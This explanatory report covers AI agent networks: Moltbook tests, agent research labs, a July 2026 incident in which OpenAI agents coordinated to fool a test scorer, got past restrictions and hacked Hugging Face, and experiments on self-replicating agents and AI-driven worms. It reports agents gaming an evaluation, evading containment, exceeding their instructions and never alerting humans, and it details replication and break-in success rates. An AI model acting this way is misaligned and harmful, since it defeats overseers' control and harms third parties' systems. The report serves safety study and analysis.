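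The hardest part of the test used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many subjects. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. On Moltbook, at least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole produced the right answer for 0.14%.

Most of that gap exists because 98.4% of the posts received no comments. Only 35 questions started any discussion. At least one comment was right on 11.4% of these, and the discussion as a whole was right on 8.6%, while the two models alone scored 14.3% and 20.0% on the same questions. Those percentages represent between three and seven correct answers, so they are weak evidence of how well Moltbook's agents reason together when they do talk.

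Li and colleagues also checked whether the discussions contained useful hints. They removed any explicit answers, gave the remaining comments to nine models and asked them the 35 questions again. Three models did better, one did the same and five did worse. This isn't surprising, since about three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant and only 3.6% contained correct reasoning.

The second part was much easier. The researchers took 103 school-level maths problems and had different accounts post the necessary facts as separate comments. One comment might say that a basketball player plays 40 games a year, and another that she scores 21 points a game. Other agents ignored 93 of the problems. They posted 12 attempted solutions to the remaining ten, and 11 were correct, which showed that they could combine information from several sources even though they rarely did.

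In the last part, agents only had to read the latest number in a count and post the next one. Of 50 such threads, 35 got no reply. The other 15 got 17 comments in total, six of which continued the count correctly. Most of the rest were spam or off topic.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that general ability appears once enough capable agents share a network, but much weaker evidence against patchwork AGI as Tomašev and colleagues describe it. In a market, an agent that ignored 90% of its customers would soon lose them, and a coordinator would send each problem to an agent responsible for answering it. Research swarms and the OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026 are better evidence of what happens when agents have a reason to cooperate.

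### From social network to laboratory

To try to provide the missing structure, Weidener and colleagues responded to Moltbook's failures with two platforms for scientific research by agents, ClawdLab and Beach.science.

ClawdLab divides agents into laboratories and gives each agent a fixed role. A principal investigator plans the research, a scout reviews the literature, an analyst runs calculations, a critic looks for faults and a synthesiser writes up the results. The principal investigator can do everything, but the other agents can't take on work outside their roles. The roles can run on different models, so the critic won't necessarily share the analyst's blind spots.

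On Moltbook, popularity decided which posts rose to the top. In ClawdLab, a task must come with evidence that the principal investigator can check using outside tools, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The lab then votes on whether to accept the work. An operator who added a hundred agents to sway the vote would still need to produce that evidence. The principal investigator is the weak point, because a careless or malicious one could accept work without the evidence.

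In one demonstration, a lab investigated errors in protein databases. The principal investigator began with three literature reviews and added two more as results came in. A synthesiser then joined the lab, picked two of the accepted findings and published a summary within five minutes, with no human help. The division of labour worked, but it produced an initial summary of existing research rather than a discovery.

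Beach.science is looser, in that any agent can post an idea and any other can take it up. Its home page listed 52 agents, 924 hypotheses and 2,206 comments, but those numbers don't measure the quality of the hypotheses. In one trial, an agent studying how a short protein fragment binds to its target handled the scientific reasoning itself, but its operator had to help it install software, remind it to check its results and tell it when to post them.

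Both platforms were prototypes when Weidener and colleagues described them in early 2026. Only the developers' own agents had used ClawdLab, and Beach.science's planned system for rewarding good work with more computing time wasn't running yet. The researchers had no long-term performance data for ClawdLab and called their claims about Beach.science "architectural and aspirational". The designs are a sensible response to what Moltbook lacked, but there isn't yet evidence that they work.

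### Whether one strong model makes the patchwork unnecessary

A sceptic could accept the arguments about markets and protocols and still doubt that a patchwork will matter, because there is little reason to connect ten limited models if one general model can do the whole job. Single models beat the network in the Moltbook test, and they don't have to pass work through a chain where mistakes can build up. Genewein and colleagues observe that many of today's specialists are also general models with different instructions. The weaknesses that made the patchwork attractive in 2025 have shrunk too. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has since translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

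The reply that specialists are cheaper has some force. Suppose a general model charges $1 for a report and gets it right 90% of the time, while a chain of specialists charges 20 cents and gets it right 60% of the time. If the buyer can recognise a bad report and order another, a good one costs an average of about $1.11 from the general model and 33 cents from the chain. If the buyer can't tell, they will end up relying on a wrong report from the chain four times in ten, and the saving probably isn't worth it. Specialists are therefore most likely to succeed where answers are easy to check.

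Falling prices weaken this reply but don't defeat it. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. If both prices in the example fell tenfold, the chain would still cost a fifth as much, but the saving on each report would shrink from 80 cents to 8. That saving might not justify the effort of connecting ten agents unless the buyer needed a very large number of reports, such as a million.

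Specialisation is a better reply when agents differ in what they have access to rather than in skill. Making a model more capable doesn't give it a bank's private records, legal standing or a body. Tomašev and colleagues expect that people may supply some of these. A network could therefore do things that its most intelligent member couldn't do alone, however capable it became.

But if that member can already do most intellectual work, the network isn't a patchwork AGI, but a single AGI with help from other agents. The same problem arises with the coordinator, which may need to be close to general itself to split any request into suitable parts and judge the results. Most of the network's general ability would then be in the coordinator. Human firms show that this isn't inevitable, since no manager can do every job in a large company, but their employees are already generally intelligent.

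The hypothesis therefore depends partly on timing, because groups of limited agents must reach general ability before any single model does. Each improvement in the leading models makes that less likely, although it also makes groups of those models more capable.

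## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had set to work separately found one another and divided up work on a shared problem. Many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident preceded Amodei's warning about swarms. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, OpenAI's agents had a reason to cooperate, because they were stuck on a test and could help one another.

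OpenAI published a technical report in August. On the same day, three outside researchers published a study of how the agents had behaved, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and worked with METR on contract. The study relied on logs of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Descriptions in this section of what an agent believed or wanted refer to what it wrote in that reasoning.

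### From an impossible task to an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a security test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with different computing budgets and intended each to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to reach the flag.

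Late on 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks began leaving notes in an internal service that all the agents used to install software. In its first message, it asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning.

Within hours the group had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. However, the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would check their logs and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They then worked together mainly on fooling this scorer. While doing so, they got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached the internet.

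Some agents thought Hugging Face might have information about the scorer. On 11 July, after one agent found a way into the company's systems, hundreds of others stopped their own work and joined in. According to OpenAI, they took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

The attack faded early the next day, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI didn't link the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a day after agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

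### What the numbers count

Accounts of the incident give different numbers of agents, largely because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched on the test |
| 1,196 | Logs that show an agent using the main message board between 7 and 13 July |
| About 700 | Agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly in aid of the attack |
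| 533 | Agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began |

The figure of 700 is approximate because it comes from a language model that searched the logs for signs of participation. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave no count in its own report but called the figure of 700 accurate. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) gave 700 as the number of agents that communicated, but that number was closer to 1,200.

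When the attack started, 533 agents were already established on the board. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) incorrectly gave this as the number of attackers. More than 90% of those agents joined the attack, some only briefly, which makes at least 480 attackers. The other 200 or so must have reached the board later, or only shortly before the attack.

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in this period, or nearly 60 each. The raw record contains 1.2 million entries because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. At least 24,778 messages were replies that named a sender or recipient, so the agents were answering one another.

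Most agents in the test never used the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% did, mainly agents that were stuck and had time to look for another way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join.

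### The limits of the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits they worked with at most about 285 logs, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third, OpenAI gave them the 1,196 logs in the table. To check that this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. They found the likely author of 99, which means that few of the agents on the board can be missing from the set.

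Interpreting the logs was harder. Many were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. The investigators warn that this may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They also used Sol to search for large joint projects and team structures, but ran out of time to read much of what it found. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of how the agents worked together.

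OpenAI also set the dates and agreed the questions in advance. It could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so almost all the evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

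### How a coordinator emerged

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes on the work so far. The new agent decided to find a way to delegate the work instead of trying to do it all itself. Although nobody had appointed it leader, it went on to send hundreds of assignments to other agents.

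On 9 July this coordinator sent about 20% of all the assignments on the board. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5%, as it became less active and other coordinators took over. Agents that received an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that the investigators chose at random, nine had at some point received work that began with this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share among all agents could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half.

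The attack on Hugging Face had different leaders. One of the main ones was the first agent to run its own commands on the company's machines. It assigned other agents to separate "lanes" of work. Leech and Fraser describe the hierarchy as based on merit, but computing budgets probably mattered too, because an agent could coordinate others for days only if OpenAI had given it enough computing to run that long.

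The investigators had Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and it found that only 25 were responding to an assignment or a division of labour. The others seem to have read the board and picked something to do. Nobody checked the labels carefully, but they suggest that the agents organised themselves more through the board than through any leader.

The agents also invented rules for working together. An agent could declare itself the owner of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could post it. It looked at how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and posted the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

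Other attempts went badly. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead. Another asked everyone to leave its work alone but found that someone had changed it.

New habits spread unevenly. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long to use. Other agents began using this second mailbox, and the practice spread. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents started adding digital signatures to prove who they were. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

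The group organised itself this quickly partly because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short and cryptic to make sense on their own. They suggest that the agents could fill in the gaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This supports the idea that copies are easy to coordinate, but it also means that a mixed group of agents might not have organised itself so quickly.

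### What agents gave up for the group

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing the test. Early on, agents wanted to know whether they could restart their working environments, and one agreed to try something that might permanently crash its own. It announced the experiment and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, the others had concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

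Later the main coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, especially ones with little budget left. Recruiters could be pushy. When one volunteer tried to delay a promised experiment by two hours, a recruiter told it to honour its commitment, because its own chance of passing was already gone and the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it apparently went ahead. Another agent gave up a very large remaining budget after others urged it to "sacrifice".

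In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, who studies the political economy of superintelligence at Anthropic, said that one of the report's most striking findings was the agents' willingness to put the collective ahead of their own goals.

The volunteers often gave up less than it sounds, so they need not have been especially selfless to help the group. Many were close to the end of their runs anyway. Others believed the scorer would fail them because they had already seen the flag in a way that broke the rules. The agent that gave up its large budget reasoned that its "own utility" might already be near zero.

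Agents also limited the risks they took. The agent that invented a method for studying the scorer planned to try an ambitious version on itself. It then estimated that the experiment had more than a 20% chance of ruining the agent's result and was unlikely to help much, so it cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer.

Still, self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. They regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they rarely traded one favour directly for another. The investigators looked for agents that helped others without a clear benefit to themselves and found many. They didn't notice any agents that took the group's help while steering everyone else towards their own problem.

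### How far the work resembled research

The agents' study of the scorer resembled a research project. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so no agent could watch the scorer work. One agent proposed a way to send information back to the board after a run ended. A few early volunteers showed that the idea could work, but they learned little and interest faded. The coordinator then revived the project and put particular agents in charge of it. Several more attempts failed before a volunteer, with help from at least half a dozen others, returned part of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used that result to design more precise experiments.

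A single agent couldn't have done this, however capable it was, because another agent had to keep running to read the result. Wijk and colleagues think the group also reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This kind of collective ability is more useful than any found on Moltbook. However, the investigators didn't run a single agent with the same total budget for comparison, so nobody knows how large the group's advantage was.

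The agents also tried to explain why their working environments sometimes restarted without warning. They first blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped that explanation when others reported restarts despite having plenty of free memory. One agent decided the restarts followed a schedule and told the others to prepare for the next wave, which didn't arrive when predicted. Eventually another agent built an automatic logging system to distinguish between several explanations, which seems to have revealed one minor detail. The agents made and tested hypotheses and published their failures, but they were often overconfident about patterns in very little data.

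The agents' biggest mistake was believing that the scorer checked how they had obtained their flags. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't have. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out in the first few hours.

The mistake was understandable, because the published paper had led the agents to expect the check and an agent never saw its own score. The coordinator wanted volunteers to find out whether they had passed, which might have exposed the error. The investigators describe no case in which this worked, though they couldn't determine how the last attempt ended. The group was very good at dividing up the work but much worse at questioning the assumption behind it, as one would expect from many copies of one model that had read the same paper.

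The agents did only the most basic kind of research and development. They wrote tools, notes and working rules for one another, but they didn't train a model or change any weights. They also found no general way to fool the scorer between 8 and 13 July. The investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### What OpenAI had already supplied

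The agents chose their own leaders and projects, but OpenAI had already trained the main model to persist with difficult work and collaborate with other agents. That model was an unreleased research system about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. In some training tasks, OpenAI gave models an official tool for delegating work and exchanging messages. OpenAI thinks the models generalised from this and began looking for partners even when the tool wasn't available.

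The first improvised message board appeared in May. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents discovered such notes and added their own. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level. More serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, had risen sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour because it helped agents finish their tasks.

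This makes the July board look less like a sudden invention. OpenAI rebuilt the software service on 6 July and erased its messages, so agents launched from 7 July couldn't read them. But the habit of looking for other agents had probably entered the main model's weights, and a new board was running within about a day of the restart. OpenAI's training seems to have unintentionally turned occasional cooperation into a more reliable habit.

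OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. When it later repeated the test with its products' instructions and surrounding software, it found that the models' tendency to break into systems could fall more than 100-fold. These experiments were preliminary, and they tested single agents rather than a swarm already under way. But they suggest that the July agents' behaviour isn't a good guide to how often ordinary users' agents would do the same.

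Finally, OpenAI paid for everything. Leech and Fraser estimate that the computing behind the attack would have cost roughly $150,000 to $1 million at consumer prices. The agents didn't have to earn that money, find a host for the model or persuade anyone to keep it running.

### Rogue agents or bad containment

Some people put most of the blame on the test. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said that researchers had essentially triggered the incident by giving the models about 200 impossible tasks. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once, but accepts that the models were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims its developers hadn't intended.

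OpenAI's timeline supports the case that it contained the agents badly. An internal team had noticed the message board by late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using a board during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. The agents' activity then grew so heavy that it knocked out the software service on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found and restarted the tests three days later, but the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't understood the board's significance.

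The incident is also weak evidence that a swarm could spread through the wider internet. Vishal Misra's argument that the internet's variety protects it has some force here, because the agents met inside one company, on one shared service, and nearly all used one model. Variety would slow such a group down, but it didn't stop this one from finding previously unknown weaknesses in software from outside OpenAI and getting deep into another company's systems.

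Poor containment explains how the agents could attack Hugging Face, but not why they did. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and in a sample of 10 to 30 logs, Wijk and colleagues found that they often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the test. One agent admitted that the attack was out of scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it." These findings contradict an early account in Fortune (2026), which held that the agents didn't know they were hacking and were simply completing a task.

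The group sometimes restrained its members. One agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. Another agent saw what was happening at Hugging Face, called it malicious and stayed out. But this hesitation rarely changed what agents did. The investigators searched all the logs and found between three and six agents that thought about alerting a human, but none did. Some said that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

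The agents' motives are less clear. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal, whereas Wijk and colleagues think most wanted information about the scorer. Sol judged that about 60 of the 100 agents in the sample mainly wanted this information, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' logs. It also labelled 66 as having a broader interest in obtaining infrastructure or login details, which Leech and Fraser call power-seeking. The evidence is too weak for that term, since an agent may want access to a machine only because it expects to find something useful there.

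"Rogue" is a fair description of the agents, because many knowingly went beyond their instructions, but they were not independent of OpenAI. Mother Jones reported that Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. However, a takeover would require the agents to survive an attempt to switch them off. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down nearly all work involving the main model's family and locked away the weights. The agents had run commands on other companies' machines, but neither report describes an agent setting up a working copy of its model outside OpenAI.

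## Tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers

The July agents could attack other companies' machines while running on OpenAI's own computers. An ownerless swarm couldn't rely on that arrangement, so its agents would have to copy themselves to other people's computers. Researchers had already produced some laboratory evidence of the kind Thickstun had in mind.

To replicate itself, an agent has to gain access to a second computer with enough memory for the model, move the weights and the harness there, install the software that runs them, and start a new agent that works without the first. Researchers have tested different combinations of these steps, so success rates from different experiments often measure different things.

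### RepliBench and its separate steps

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released RepliBench. Its 20 kinds of task covered four stages of self-copying: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, getting a copy to run on new hardware, and keeping it running there. In one task an agent had to pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it had to buy computing time from a cloud company.

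*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. But this measure gave a model ten attempts and counted it as successful if any of them worked. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts will score about 50%, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

Progress was still fast. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared models on 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to get a copy running on the new hardware and to keep their access to it.

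The institute nevertheless thought that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. It had simplified the tasks and scored them separately, whereas a real agent would have to complete them in sequence. Even if four stages each succeeded 60% of the time, all four would succeed in a row only 13% of the time.

### Copying to a computer the agent could already use

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence instead. Their first preprint, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves in more than half of their trials. The "red line" refers to international statements that name self-replication as a limit AI should not cross. A response on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, accepted that the models could copy themselves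 to another file system, but argued that there are several kinds of self-replication and that researchers should ask which systems can do each kind.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) extended the Fudan experiment to 32 systems, each combining a different open-weight model with the same harness. The researchers told each system to replicate itself, without saying how, and gave it ten trials. A trial succeeded if the copy's model and agent software were both running and answering requests.

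Eleven of the systems succeeded at least once. Larger models generally succeeded more often, from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. The smaller model succeeded only once in ten trials, but that success matters because a model of that size can run on a personal computer.

These results seemed to contradict reports by OpenAI and Google DeepMind that their models could do only a few of the tasks involved in replication. The models tested at Fudan ranked below the companies' models on many public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues complained that the companies had not described their harnesses in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The Fudan harness made the model state what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead. A poor score can therefore be due to the harness as much as the model.

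The Fudan agents had to log in to the second machine and install missing software, but they didn't have to break in, because the researchers had chosen a machine the agents could access. The experiment ran on simulated machines on a physical server, not across the internet. It showed that many models could copy themselves to another machine once they had access to it. Pan has since reported experiments in which models, with a little prompting, broke into remote computers and copied themselves there to gain resources.

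### Palisade's test of breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues, at the security lab Palisade Research, tested the break-in and the copying together. They gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a web server and install a full copy of a model and harness there. The agent had to find the server's weakness by itself. As in the Fudan experiment, a run succeeded when the copy answered requests.

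An open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen can copy its own weights to another computer because they are stored on the computer where it runs. The weights of Claude and GPT models stay on company servers, so Palisade gave those agents the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, it produced a working Qwen model. To make a second Claude, it would first have had to steal its own weights from Anthropic.

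In the best-known result, Claude's success rate rose from 6% (2 of 36 runs) with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% (29 of 36) with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, even with so few runs. GPT models' success rate rose from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026.

The researchers also recorded how far each run got. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

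| Model | Runs | Full control of the server | Weights copied | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Claude's improvement came almost entirely in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 already gained full control of the server every time, but it usually failed to move the weights or get the model running. Models had also failed at these late stages on RepliBench. The rise to 81% is therefore good evidence that models have become better at setting up complicated software, but it doesn't show whether they have become better at breaking in, because the server was too easy a target.

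Comparisons between Claude and Qwen are less reliable because one Claude agent did the whole job, whereas the Qwen agent had to hand the copying to a second agent to avoid running out of working memory. In half of the runs in which Qwen3.5-122B gained control, it never started the second agent. A better harness might raise its score considerably.

Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rates to 29 of 40 runs for Opus 4.6 and 12 of 82 for GPT-5.4. These lower rates are relevant to whether a model might try to spread on its own initiative, since a model that usually refuses even when asked seems less likely to try unprompted. They are less relevant to the risk from criminals, who can use an open-weight model and train it not to refuse.

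Palisade then tested whether copies could make copies by saving a machine after a successful run and launching the next attack from it. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts from the first copy and 6% from the second, again excluding refusals. An agent with one attempt at each of the three machines would complete the whole chain about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001).

The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain without help. Starting from one prompt on a server in Canada, it copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had rented all four servers, given three of them a security weakness, and set each one up to direct the agent to the next. The run showed that unassisted chains are possible, but the researchers did not measure how often they succeed.

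### Where 13,000 copies in twelve hours comes from

Palisade also built a public simulator to estimate how fast such agents might spread. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulation. The simulator used the success rates and copying times from the experiments, let every copy make more copies, and assumed an unlimited supply of targets.

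A short calculation gives almost the same answer. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Suppose every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time. The number of copies then multiplies by 1.81 in each round, and twelve hours contain 16 rounds:

1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,300

This assumes that every copy is as capable as Opus, but the copies in the experiment were Qwen models. If one Opus agent kept succeeding in 81% of its attacks, while the Qwen copies it created succeeded in 19% of theirs (Qwen3.5-122B's rate), there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours.

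The assumption about targets matters even more. In the experiment, the agent knew which server to attack, the server had a simple weakness and no defences, and its chips could run the model. If only one machine in a hundred were like that and each attempt took 45 minutes, even an Opus agent would have an 88% chance of making no copies in twelve hours. A real agent could reject most unsuitable machines faster, but it would first have to search for suitable ones, and the simulator left out this search.

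The number of targets is also finite, and owners remove intruders. For the number of copies to grow, each copy has to make an average of more than one new copy before someone removes it. At a success rate of 6%, each copy would need at least 17 attempts. Palisade's researchers call 13,000 an upper limit and say that strong defences would stop most attempts immediately.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

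A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. WannaCry, a worm released in 2017, damaged hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Such worms carry a fixed list of weaknesses to attack, so people can stop them by repairing those weaknesses. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm without such a list (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). A language model small enough to run on a single graphics chip studied each machine and worked out how to attack it.

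The researchers, from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere, released the worm in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines. These included Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and every machine had a common weakness that the researchers had put there. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, without human help. On average the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and placed copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. (The paper also gives 73.8% as the share of the network that it exploited, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches the share of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm had correctly identified.)

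The copies reached an average of five generations and at most seven. This is a better test of sustained spreading than Palisade's three steps, because the worm had to choose among many different machines. But the worm could never infect more than 33 machines, so the test doesn't show how fast it could spread on a larger network.

Some copies of this worm also don't include the model. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable graphics chip, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the agent software, which sent its questions to a model running elsewhere in the infected network. Those machines extended the worm's reach but couldn't plan anything if they lost contact with the model. A swarm built this way could occupy far more machines than could run its model, but it would have to do all its thinking on the few that could.

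Guan and colleagues argue that models this small, which earlier studies had mostly dismissed as too weak to be a serious threat, can reason well enough but lack knowledge. They argue that a good harness can supply it. Their harness broke the work into stages, recorded discoveries and gave the model specialist information when needed. The worm also read public security notices during the experiment and used them to exploit three weaknesses disclosed after its model was trained. So it could adapt without changing its weights, but much of its ability came from human engineering.

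### Breaking into a defended network

Palisade and the Toronto team planted the weaknesses their agents found. AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated company network, had no planted way in and much stronger defences. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through.

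Two OpenAI models solved a cybersecurity simulation before the end of the year. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July attack, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

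This was rapid progress. No model had completed AISI's easier network, which had weak defences and a planted route, until Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April.

The conditions still favoured the attacker. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. The institute had also disabled one standard Windows protection, which didn't work well in the simulation, and hadn't installed the latest security updates. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they started as if they had already got partway in, although they had no login details.

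Zero Energy was also small and had no real users, cloud services or forgotten old systems. Some of these would make an attack harder and others would make it easier, so it's hard to know how real networks would compare. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulation, but that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team.

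Results were more mixed in a test on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, roughly four times GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, and 39% of the hard ones, roughly twice Sol's rate. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

Zero Energy tested whether models could gain control of part of a network, but not whether they could replicate. They gained control with the internet switched off and without installing a copy of anything. The models are also closed, so they face the same obstacle as Claude in the Palisade experiment. A GPT-6.2 Astra agent that broke into a company could leave an open-weight model behind, but if OpenAI then cut off the agent, only the weaker model could continue.

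That obstacle may not last. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and AISI has since found a smaller gap. It cautioned that the smaller gap can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the large recent gains by closed ones. If they do keep pace, anyone will be able to download a model with the Astra models' hacking ability by late 2027. It is less clear whether such a model would fit on the machines it could break into.

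### From laboratory targets to the real internet

These experiments weaken Misra's argument that the internet's variety protects it. Variety works well against a worm with a fixed list of attacks, but less well against an agent that studies each machine. The Toronto worm spread among several kinds of machine in every run.

Variety in hardware is a stronger barrier. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and Palisade ran the model on two data-centre chips, while Qwen3.6-27B needed one. Few servers on the public internet have chips like these. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable servers that an agent can reach and break into. They didn't test whether an agent could find such servers.

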